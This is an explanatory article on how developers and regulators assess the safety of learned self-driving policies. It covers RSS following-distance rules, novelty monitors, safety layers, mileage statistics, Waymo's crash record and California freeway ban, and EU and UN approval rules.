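SafetyNet's planner is now five years old, but developers still combine learned planning with separate checks. Nikkei Business reports that a PwC consultant at the September 2026 summit called a hybrid of rule-based safety constraints and an end-to-end network the mainstream of development. (An end-to-end network goes from sensor data to driving decisions in one learned system.)

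### A formula for safe distance

A check on following distance needs a threshold. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) derives one from the worst case that a careful driver should prepare for. The model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from the company Mobileye and can check any policy, learned or hand-written.

Suppose the car ahead, at speed $v_f$, suddenly brakes at up to $b_{\text{front}}$. The car behind, at speed $v_r$, needs a response time $\rho$, during which it may still be accelerating at up to $a$. It then brakes at no less than $b_{\text{rear}}$. The smallest safe gap is

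$$d = v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}$$

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

In the motorway cut-in, the speeds are 60 and 42 km/h. With illustrative values of $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$ m/s², $b_{\text{rear}} = 6$ m/s² and $b_{\text{front}} = 8$ m/s², the gap has to be

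$$8.3 + 0.25 + 26.0 - 8.5 \approx 26 \text{ metres}$$

The other driver moved in only 15 metres ahead, so under RSS that driver created the danger. The car behind must still avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

When a car is already following another, the rule works because the gap must shrink to $d$ before the cars can touch. At that moment the rear car starts its response, and $d$ is by definition large enough for the response to end without contact. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this for motion along the lane with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof.

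RSS thus guarantees that a car will not run into the one ahead, under these assumptions:

- The car detects the vehicle ahead and measures the gap and both speeds correctly.
- The vehicle ahead brakes no harder than $b_{\text{front}}$ and does not reverse.
- The car responds within $\rho$, accelerates no harder than $a$ until then, and afterwards brakes at $b_{\text{rear}}$ or more.

If the vehicle ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops in 1.7 metres less, and in the worst case the car behind hits it at about 16 km/h. Assuming harder braking prevents this collision but requires larger gaps. With no limit on $b_{\text{front}}$, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

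The full model adds rules for sideways movement, right of way and limited visibility. If everyone followed them, there would be no collisions, but real drivers do not. The claim for a single car is therefore only that it will never cause a crash. It could still be in one, for example if it is boxed in on a motorway and cannot escape a neighbour who swerves into it.

The model does not cover perception, which has to be validated separately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose detecting each object with at least two independent subsystems and testing on about 100,000 hours of recordings. They estimate that a purely statistical proof for the whole car would instead take 30 billion miles of driving.

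### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Another kind of monitor checks for signs that the current situation differs from those in training, and hands control to a fallback if it finds any. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested whether this makes a policy trained by reinforcement learning safer. Their policy controlled a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a box and move it to a target, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary runs. They then changed the task in five ways and ran each version 100 times. They counted a run as dangerous if the arm dropped the object on the floor, or on the table from more than 10 cm.

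They compared three detectors. The first measures how far the current state is from the nearest state in ordinary runs. The second predicts a sequence of states, the third predicts only the next state, and both raise an alarm if the prediction is far off. All three did well by the usual measure. Given one moment from a changed run and one from an ordinary run, they scored the changed one as more anomalous about 90% of the time.

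An alarm must also come early enough for the fallback to prevent harm. Haider and colleagues replayed each dangerous run and switched to the fallback, which was to stop moving, at earlier and earlier moments until it prevented the drop. An alarm counted as a success only if it came by that moment. The table shows results for the detector with the best averages, which predicts the next state.

| Change | Dangerous runs out of 100 | Preventable by stopping | Preventable cases caught in time | False alarms when no intervention was needed |
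|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

On average, the three detectors caught 52% to 65% of the preventable cases, but they also raised false alarms in 81% to 85% of the cases that needed no intervention. These false alarms are partly a matter of definition. A moving box is unfamiliar even if the arm copes with it, and a detector can identify something as unfamiliar without being able to determine whether it is dangerous.

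False alarms would also be a problem in ordinary driving. Haider and colleagues set the threshold so that 99% of ordinary moments passed. In a car that runs the check ten times a second, the remaining 1% would cause a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A threshold that let more moments pass would reduce these alarms but miss more dangers. Stopping is also not always a safe response to an alarm. It could not prevent 41 of the 68 drops with the moving box, and on a motorway it can itself cause a crash.

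The choice of detector depends on the kind of novelty. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues found that leading detectors missed anomalies that show up only as a pattern over time, and that a method designed for time series caught them. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a signal that compares how likely each change of state is forwards and backwards, and found no advantage over the forward prediction alone. The paper also warns that operators learn to ignore alarms that are often false.

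Even a perfect novelty detector would miss mistakes that the policy learned in training. If the policy learned to pass parked vans too fast, at 50 km/h, from thousands of examples, the detector would not flag the next van because the situation is familiar.

### When a better policy makes the car less safe

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) show in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* why testing a safety layer once may not be enough if the policy behind it keeps improving. They trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions during training. The safety monitor stayed the same throughout. It used lidar, which the policy did not have, and braked hard if an obstacle was too close.

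They first ran each version without the monitor in 2,400 scenarios, then replayed the crashes with the monitor's emergency braking switched on for the last two seconds. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevents, so

$$\text{crashes per km with monitor} = \text{crashes per km without} \times (1 - \text{coverage})$$

In heavy traffic, the second version of the policy had 0.69 crashes per km without the monitor, and the fifth had 0.51. But the monitor's coverage fell from 75% to 60%, so the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.17 to 0.20 per km. The policy had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, and the remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent.

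All these policies drove very badly, so the figures do not apply to real cars. Terrosi and colleagues offer them only as proof that the effect can occur. Because it can, a safety case cannot rely on multiplying a new policy's failure rate by an old estimate of the safety layer's coverage. The team has to test the policy and the layer together after each retraining.

### Waymo, Wayve and NVIDIA

In a 2026 Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE, Waymo said that "end-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the company's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues that even the best models hallucinate and that a car cannot click "refresh" when this happens. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour the company, which has a head start.

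Waymo describes its safety layer as independent and "non-negotiable". The layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, but it is AI-based, so it needs its own safety analysis. It may also be less independent than Waymo claims. Waymo says the foundation model behind the driving policy also produces "signals for trajectory validation", so the layer, like the Critic, may miss dangers that the policy misses. Neither post reports how often the layer intervenes or how many crashes it prevents.

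Wayve, a London company that develops end-to-end driving systems, argues that engineers cannot write rules for very unusual situations. Its vice-president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in such situations, whereas human drivers become more cautious when they don't know what comes next. Wayve's system produces a safety map of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths.

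The two companies' views are closer than this suggests. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, agrees that more data alone will not remove hallucinations and that the architecture must be safe by design. The companies disagree mainly about whether the protection should be a separate layer. A separate layer is easier to inspect, which matters to customers such as Nissan, whose technology chief told Reuters that it is hard to see how Wayve's system makes decisions. A learned system may cope better where no rule fits, but Wayve has yet to show this without a safety driver in the car. Futurum Group's *Wayve and Uber Put British AI on London's Roads* lists removing the safety driver in London as a future step.

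NVIDIA runs an end-to-end system built on its Alpamayo model alongside a classical system that has its own safety-certified perception and planning. An arbitration layer compares their paths in real time and selects one. In TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang says that the car falls back on the simpler system when confidence is low. The classical system's separate perception may catch objects that Alpamayo misses. But a policy can be confident and wrong, so the arbiter also has to detect bad paths that come with high confidence.

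### What the team no longer has to show, and what it has to show instead

A safety layer helps most with requirements that engineers can write as rules about the path. If the layer rejects every path through a red light, engineers no longer have to prove through the dataset audit that the policy learned to stop in all conditions. A reward with no term for red lights also does less harm.

The layer still has to detect that the light is red, usually with a perception network that has its own training dataset. The same questions about rare conditions, wrong labels and overlapping test data apply to that dataset, but they are easier to answer because annotators are more likely to agree on the colour of a light than on the best way to drive past a van.

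Prediction is harder to check. Suppose the policy plans to pass a cyclist closely at night. If the layer's prediction model was trained on the same recordings as the policy, and they show no cyclists swerving around potholes, it will predict that the cyclist rides straight, and the layer will approve the path. A minimum passing distance would prevent this only if somebody included it and set it wide enough.

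When the pedestrian is behind the parked van, a check like SafetyNet's has no detected person to compare the path with, so it may approve 50 km/h. A rule for limited visibility could hold the car to 30 km/h, even if every driver in the dataset went too fast and no pedestrian in the simulator ever stepped out. The team would have to show that the car recognises the space hidden by a van, at night and in rain, and that the rule assumes a realistic walking speed for a hidden pedestrian.

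## How much evidence would show that a learned policy is safe on the road?

After auditing the dataset and the simulator, a team can test the finished car on real roads and count what goes wrong. This test doesn't depend on how faithful a simulator is, but the worst events are so rare that even a dangerous car can drive a very long way without one.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car causes $F$ deaths per mile on average, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without a death is

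$$(1-F)^n \approx e^{-Fn}$$

When $Fn = 3$, this chance is about 5%. A team whose car has driven $n$ miles without a death can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million miles without a death, this upper limit is three deaths per million miles, which is about 300 times the rate for American drivers.

That rate was 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. To show that a car is no worse, a team would need $3/0.0000000102$, or about 294 million miles without a death. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation with the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. The requirement has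 grown since then because human driving has become slightly safer.

A car five times safer than the average driver would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in 294 million miles, and so of failing this test. After one death, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, so the team would need about 465 million miles in total.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, a team would have to observe 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Under their test for whether a car is safer than human drivers, a car that is truly 20% safer would need about 5.3 billion miles at today's death rate just to have a roughly 50% chance of passing.

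Injuries are far more common than deaths, so testing a car's injury rate takes far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and about 4 million miles without an injury could show that a car matches it.

All these figures depend on the human rate chosen for comparison. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) reproduces research by Waymo on the 50 most populous US urban areas. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A company would therefore need 8.4 times as many miles without a fatal crash to show that its policy matches Boston's drivers as to show that it matches Memphis's.

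### Where the figure of 30 billion miles comes from

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a much stricter target of one death per billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. They put the human rate at one death per million hours and assume that society will accept machines only if they are a thousand times safer.

Even 30 billion miles without a death would not be conclusive, because a car with twice the permitted rate would have a 14% chance of driving that far without one. By the rule of three, the team would need 90 billion death-free miles. One death per million hours at 30 mph is 3.3 per 100 million miles, more than three times the current US rate, so to meet the target the car would have to be about 300 times safer than today's American drivers. For a car ten times safer than they are, the rule of three gives 2.9 billion death-free miles, which is still more than a test fleet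 can drive.

A simulator can cover such distances cheaply, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the policy. Suppose a simulator predicts one policy's accident probability to within one in a billion. Engineers then change the policy, and with a probability of one in 100 million, the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. If the simulated drivers are not confused, the simulator misses a risk ten times its supposed error.

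A simulator's accuracy for one way of driving doesn't carry over to another, as with the simulated drivers who always yield. But engineers can also check a simulator's parts separately, so a useful simulator may not need billions of miles of validation.

Some developers count disengagements, the times when a safety driver had to take over, instead of accidents. Disengagements happen much more often, so the data accumulate faster. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a company can keep the count low by driving on easy roads, and that the link between near-accidents and accidents probably doesn't hold in rare, difficult cases.

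### Testing rare events more often

A simulator saves miles mainly by skipping uneventful driving. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in one of every 100,000 passes, and the policy hits 2% of these pedestrians. That is two collisions in 10 million passes. Estimating the collision rate to within about 20% takes about 100 collisions, which would require about 500 million passes if pedestrians stepped out as rarely in the simulator as on the road.

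Importance sampling gets the same precision from 10,000 passes. The team makes a pedestrian step out in half of them, which is 50,000 times too often, and corrects for this by giving each collision a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{natural probability}}{\text{probability in the test}} = \frac{0.00001}{0.5} = \frac{1}{50{,}000}$$

The 10,000 passes contain about 5,000 pedestrians and 100 collisions, so the estimate is

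$$\frac{100 \times 1/50{,}000}{10{,}000} = 0.0000002$$

or two collisions in 10 million passes, as before.

In real traffic, danger often comes from a sequence of moves by several drivers, and it is hard to work out by hand which moves to make more frequent. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained simulated drivers to find these moves, using only the safety-critical moments of each drive. It then tested a real automated car amid simulated traffic on test tracks and reweighted the results. This was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. If the same factors applied to the 294 million miles, between about 3,000 and 300,000 miles would be enough.

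The weights correct for the team's changes to the frequencies, but not for errors in the original frequencies. Suppose pedestrians actually step out once in 20,000 passes, five times as often as the team assumed. Suppose also that the policy hits 6% of them, three times the simulated rate, because real pedestrians hesitate more than simulated ones. The true collision rate is then 15 times the estimate. Running more simulated passes would make the estimate look more precise without correcting either error. The frequency is often the less reliable of the two numbers because fleets record so few of these events.

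Importance sampling can also miss a danger that nobody thought to make more frequent. Suppose that once in a million passes someone opens the van's door into the car's path, and the policy always hits it. These collisions are five times as common as those with pedestrians. But if the simulator opens the door only at its natural frequency, there is a 99.5% chance that it will stay shut in all 5,000 simulated passes without a pedestrian. The team would then report two collisions in 10 million passes when the true figure is 12.

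### What is left of the evidence after an update?

The rule of three assumes that the rate stays the same for all $n$ miles, but companies keep changing their software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the strict view that changing a single line of planning code means restarting the mileage count, because the change may have introduced a new failure. On this view, every retraining of a learned policy would also restart the count.

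On the strict view, a company that updates its cars every few weeks could never collect enough miles. Counting every old mile in full, on the other hand, assumes that the update did no harm. Bayesian methods allow something in between. They start with a probability for each possible death rate and revise these probabilities as evidence comes in. If all rates are equally likely at the start and no deaths occur, the 95% limit is again $3/n$. A team can give the old miles a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, so that the limit becomes

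$$\frac{3}{w\,n_{\text{old}} + n_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose the old version drove 200 million miles without a death and the new one has driven 20 million, also without a death. If the old miles count in full, the limit is 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. If they have a weight of 0.1, the limit is 7.5, and if they have a weight of zero, it is 15. Simulated miles can be weighted in the same way, according to how well the simulator has predicted results on the road.

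The answer depends largely on the weight, and the team can't choose the weight from the absence of deaths. It has to justify the choice with other evidence, for example by running both versions through the same scenarios and comparing more frequent events such as hard braking or minor collisions.

New miles are better at revealing frequent faults than rare ones. Suppose a team thinks there is a 5% chance that an update introduced a fault that kills someone once in a million miles. After 3 million miles without a death, that chance falls to about 0.3%. If the possible fault kills once in 100 million miles, the same 3 million miles lower the chance only from 5% to 4.9%. A company can therefore release an update to a few cars first to catch a frequent fault, but this won't catch a rare one.

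### Estimating the parts instead of the whole car

BMW used a broader Bayesian approach for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company avoided the "approval trap", in which developers build a car first and then need years of driving to prove it safe. BMW estimated the uncertainty in each part from experiments, field data and expert knowledge. It then simulated many possible drives to see how these uncertainties combine into a risk for the whole car, and analysed which uncertainties affect that risk most.

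Their simplest example has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. The Bayesian estimates of their failure probabilities are $p_1 = 1/1002$, $p_2 = 2/1002$ and $p_3 = 3/1002$, so even the sensor that never failed gets a probability above zero. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

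$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 0.000011$$

or about one in 90,000. A team that tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, which is 100 times as many encounters.

This reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose heavy spray blinds all three sensors in one in 10,000 encounters. The system then fails about ten times as often as estimated, but there is a 90% chance that 1,000 encounters would include no such case. Werling and colleagues present independence as an assumption for a first analysis, and a safety case would have to support it with evidence.

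The method also needs a system whose parts engineers can test separately. A single network that turns camera images into steering has no such parts, though a separate safety layer would provide one. This is another argument for combining an end-to-end policy with a classical system, as NVIDIA does.

*Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?*, an article on Motor1's French site, describes Halos SAFE, NVIDIA's framework for collecting evidence. The framework links simulation, hardware tests, road tests and monitoring of cars already in use. NVIDIA uses this approach because, it says, nobody can demonstrate a rate of one critical event per tens of millions of hours with a test fleet. Even for one event per 10 million hours, the rule of three requires 30 million hours without an event, which would take 100 cars driving nonstop 34 years. The framework is not a certification and does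 not guarantee that a car is safe.

### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, enough to measure their injury crash rate directly. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, the two rates amount to about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. With 182 crashes, chance alone could shift Waymo's rate by only about 15% in either direction.

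The comparison counts every injury crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are never reported to the police. The second adjustment raises the human rate, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%.

An independent study found almost the same reduction. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million miles and reports 81% fewer injury crashes. For crashes of all severities, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

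The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a policy that beats it may still be less safe than an attentive driver. Jacobs also notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower streets probably explain some of the difference in severity. Waymo's adjustment for location should reduce this problem, but the company lacks the mileage data needed to adjust for time of day.

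The size of the reduction varies greatly between types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Deaths are still too rare to show whether the death rate is below the national rate. Even if nobody had died in any crash during those 271 million miles, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the national rate of 1.02. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to assess deaths separately.

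The 82% is also an average over all the software versions that have driven without a human driver. Waymo combines them because dividing the miles between versions would leave too few crashes in each group. Recent versions count for more because the fleet has grown, but the figure cannot show whether the latest version is better or worse than the one before it. Waymo decides whether to release a new version based on its safety case, then uses the crash record to check that the process works.

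### Why California barred the same cars from freeways

Waymo began driverless trips on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In May 2026 it paused them because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled almost 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the recall notice described cars entering closed work zones more than a dozen times.

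On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended its freeway rides in other states too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

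The ban is consistent with the crash record because the two concern different roads and different events. Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates for surface streets because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. It also counts only crashes, so it excludes cases where a car drives past construction workers without hitting anyone.

Even if the comparison had included freeways, the problem would barely have changed the result. If cars had entered closures 20 times, with a 10% chance of injuring someone each time, that would have added two injury crashes to the existing 182 and lowered the reduction by about 0.2 percentage points. Passengers and other road users as a group would still be much safer than with human drivers, but the risk to someone repairing the road depends on how often a car that reaches a closure drives into it.

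The rule of three also applies to closures. To show that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. These encounters would also have to be independent, and the three cars on Route 101 are a sign that they may not be. Cars with the same policy are likely to make the same mistake at the same arrangement of cones, so 60 cars correctly passing each of 50 closures would be closer to 50 independent tests than to 3,000.

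According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May. Evidence that the correction worked had to come from closures the updated cars encountered. Ordinary freeway miles between July and November could add little. The DMV has said it will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo could gather that evidence by testing its cars on varied closures on test tracks, in simulation and on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, but not by driving millions more miles on city streets.

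## What do standards and vehicle approval rules ask for?

Most rules for approving automated cars require a safe car and evidence of its safety, while detailed instructions about training data appear mainly in voluntary standards. For example, California's condition for letting Waymo back onto freeways covers how the cars respond to a closure, not how they learned to respond.

### Where ISO 26262 stops

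ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. For example, a brake controller might lose power, or a programming error might make it release the brakes. Engineers specify what the system must do, divide this into specifications for smaller and smaller parts, and check each part against its specification.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how machine learning fits this process in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. They found that the standard calls for a complete specification, but a learned component has a training set instead, which is always incomplete. Many of the software techniques that the standard recommends are also meant for code written by a person. An end-to-end network fits even less well, because the standard is designed for systems made of separate components that engineers can check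 one by one.

A car can also be dangerous when nothing in it has malfunctioned. If a policy passes the parked van at 50 km/h because the drivers in its training data did, the sensors, computer and brakes may all be working as specified. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, which come from the limits of the intended function or from foreseeable misuse. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers then reduce the risk from the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones.

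ISO/PAS 8800 applies the ideas of both standards to components that use AI. It also adds the dataset lifecycle and the safety properties used earlier to audit recordings of human driving. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard needs.

All three documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but a law can also give them influence without making them binding. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), for example, requires assessors of automated driving systems to be competent in ISO 26262 and in ISO/PAS 21448, the forerunner of ISO 21448. That rule does not require manufacturers to follow either document, but those that ignore them will have to explain their methods to assessors trained in them. The regulation predates ISO/PAS 8800.

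### How the EU judges a simulator

The EU regulation applies to fully automated vehicles that serve a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that a March 2026 amendment lifted the limit on vehicle numbers for automated parking.

Manufacturers may use simulation as part of their evidence if they can show that the simulator is credible. Part 4 of the regulation's Annex III names five properties to investigate:

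- Capability: what the simulation can do, and what risks come with using it.
- Accuracy: how well it reproduces the target data.
- Correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are.
- Usability: what training and experience its users need.
- Fitness for purpose: how well it suits the ODD and the assessment.

The manufacturer documents its evidence in a "simulation handbook". For the parked van, part of that evidence would concern braking on a wet street. As in the earlier calculation, a simulated car that passes at 30 km/h, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops with 2 metres to spare. The main steps would look like this, with invented numbers:

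1. Data pedigree: the manufacturer records which measurements it used to validate the brake model, such as 200 stops on a wet track, and shows that they cover what the simulator is supposed to reproduce.
2. Verification: engineers check that the program solves its equations correctly. If it updates ten times a second and moves the car at the speed it has at the end of each step, the car will stop about 40 cm too early.
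3. Sensitivity analysis: they vary the inputs to find out which matter most. An extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds 0.83 metres to the stopping distance, and brakes that are 10% weaker add about 0.6 metres.
4. Validation: they compare simulated stops with real ones, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
5. Uncertainty: they work out how far all the remaining errors together could shift the result.

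If 0.1 seconds and 10% are the standard deviations of the delay and the braking strength, and the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the stopping distance is

$$\sqrt{0.83^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 1.0 \text{ metre}$$

The 2-metre margin is then only two standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 2% chance that the real car would hit the pedestrian even though the simulated one stops in time.

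The regulation calls for manufacturers to distinguish two sources of such uncertainty. If the road surface varies from street to street, about one encounter in 45 would end in a collision, however carefully the team measured. If the team hasn't measured the delay well, more measurements would reduce the uncertainty. The manufacturer has to add a safety margin for any remaining uncertainty. To keep a margin of three standard deviations, the car would have to pass the van at about 28 km/h.

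Part 4 gives no figure for how closely a simulator must match reality. The manufacturer chooses the tolerance and has to justify it for the purpose of the test. This flexibility makes sense, because an error of half a metre matters much more beside a parked van than on an empty motorway. It could also lead two authorities to different verdicts on the same simulator. They assess the manufacturer's documents, and Part 4 allows but does not require them to run physical tests of the complete simulation tool.

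The hardest requirement to meet is that the manufacturer has to choose validation scenarios so that the simulator performs the same way in scenarios outside that set. The simulator whose drivers always yield would appear to meet this requirement after a comparison with 100,000 human merges, until a policy began to choose tight gaps.

Simulation can't be the only basis for approval. The authority must also carry out or witness physical tests on a track or on the road, and the minimum list of tests depends on the ODD. These tests cover both hazards that the SMIRK developers identified for their emergency brake. The car must avoid a pedestrian dummy that crosses at 5 km/h and must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. Another test covers roadworks marked by signs and cones, the situation in which Waymo's cars failed.

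In that list, only the test for parking facilities includes a pedestrian who is hidden at first and then crosses the car's path. An authority can add a parked van to the street tests if the ODD includes streets with parked vehicles, but this depends on someone thinking to add it.

ISO/PAS 34506, a voluntary specification from 2026, also covers virtual test environments. It qualifies them based on their performance, the process used to develop them and how testers use them. Good performance alone would not be enough, because a simulator that accurately reproduces braking on dry roads can still give wrong results when a team uses it to test braking on snow.

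### UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the global rules in Geneva on 24 June 2026 as two texts with similar content, because countries regulate cars in different ways. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States.

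As of early December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July 2026 giving the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object, and almost two months remain. If more than one-fifth of the parties object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it counts as adopted and takes effect at once, except in countries that have objected or have said that they will not apply it yet.

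The GTR takes effect only through national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, each party is expected to start adopting all or part of it. A country that cannot do so must explain why in writing. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases and work zones. The public can comment until at least 31 July 2027, as GlobalAutoRegs reports.

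China has moved faster, with a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, that applies to new types of automated vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said the country's regulation was based on the draft GTR, with more detailed provisions added. GlobalAutoRegs includes excerpts from the meeting's report on its page about *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the proposal for Regulation 185 from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum.

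electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that Regulation 185 provides a common framework on which countries can base their own approvals. Even where the regulation applies, it alone will not authorize a driverless car to use the road.

The older Regulation 157 contains a formula for when a car must avoid a vehicle that cuts in. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the new texts rely less on such strict pass/fail criteria and more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring of cars in use. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The GTR text put to the vote in June included an amendment that requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

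The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, which should be a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's crash comparison. But the wording summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers explain how they determine this level of safety and gives no method preference over the others. One company might measure its car against a mathematical model of an attentive driver and another against crash statistics, which would make their results hard to compare.

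A guidance document is meant to make authorities apply the rules in the same way. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum had it on the agenda in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027. Regulation 185 itself has some gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom submitted a paper in September 2026 pointing out requirements in it that have no matching provision for assessing them.

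### Simulators for testing and simulators for training

The EU's credibility framework covers any simulator that a manufacturer uses to validate a driving system, but Part 4 does not cover a simulator used only for training. A company could train its policy in a simulator that has no parked vans and then validate it in a different, credible one, and only the validation simulator would need a handbook. The "data pedigree" concerns the data behind the simulator, not the recordings that a policy imitated.

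If a company trains and tests a policy in the same simulator, the framework applies, but the policy may still exploit a simulator error that the validation scenarios miss. AMLAS-RL examines the training environment directly, but it is not part of the approval rules.

The regulation's reasoning would support a wider scope. Under Part 4, how thoroughly a simulation tool is assessed depends on how badly people could be hurt and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. The results a system learned from influence it more than most others do. The Commission adapted this test from ISO 26262, which requires engineers to qualify some of the tools they use in development, so a manufacturer that follows ISO 26262 might have to consider its training simulator anyway.

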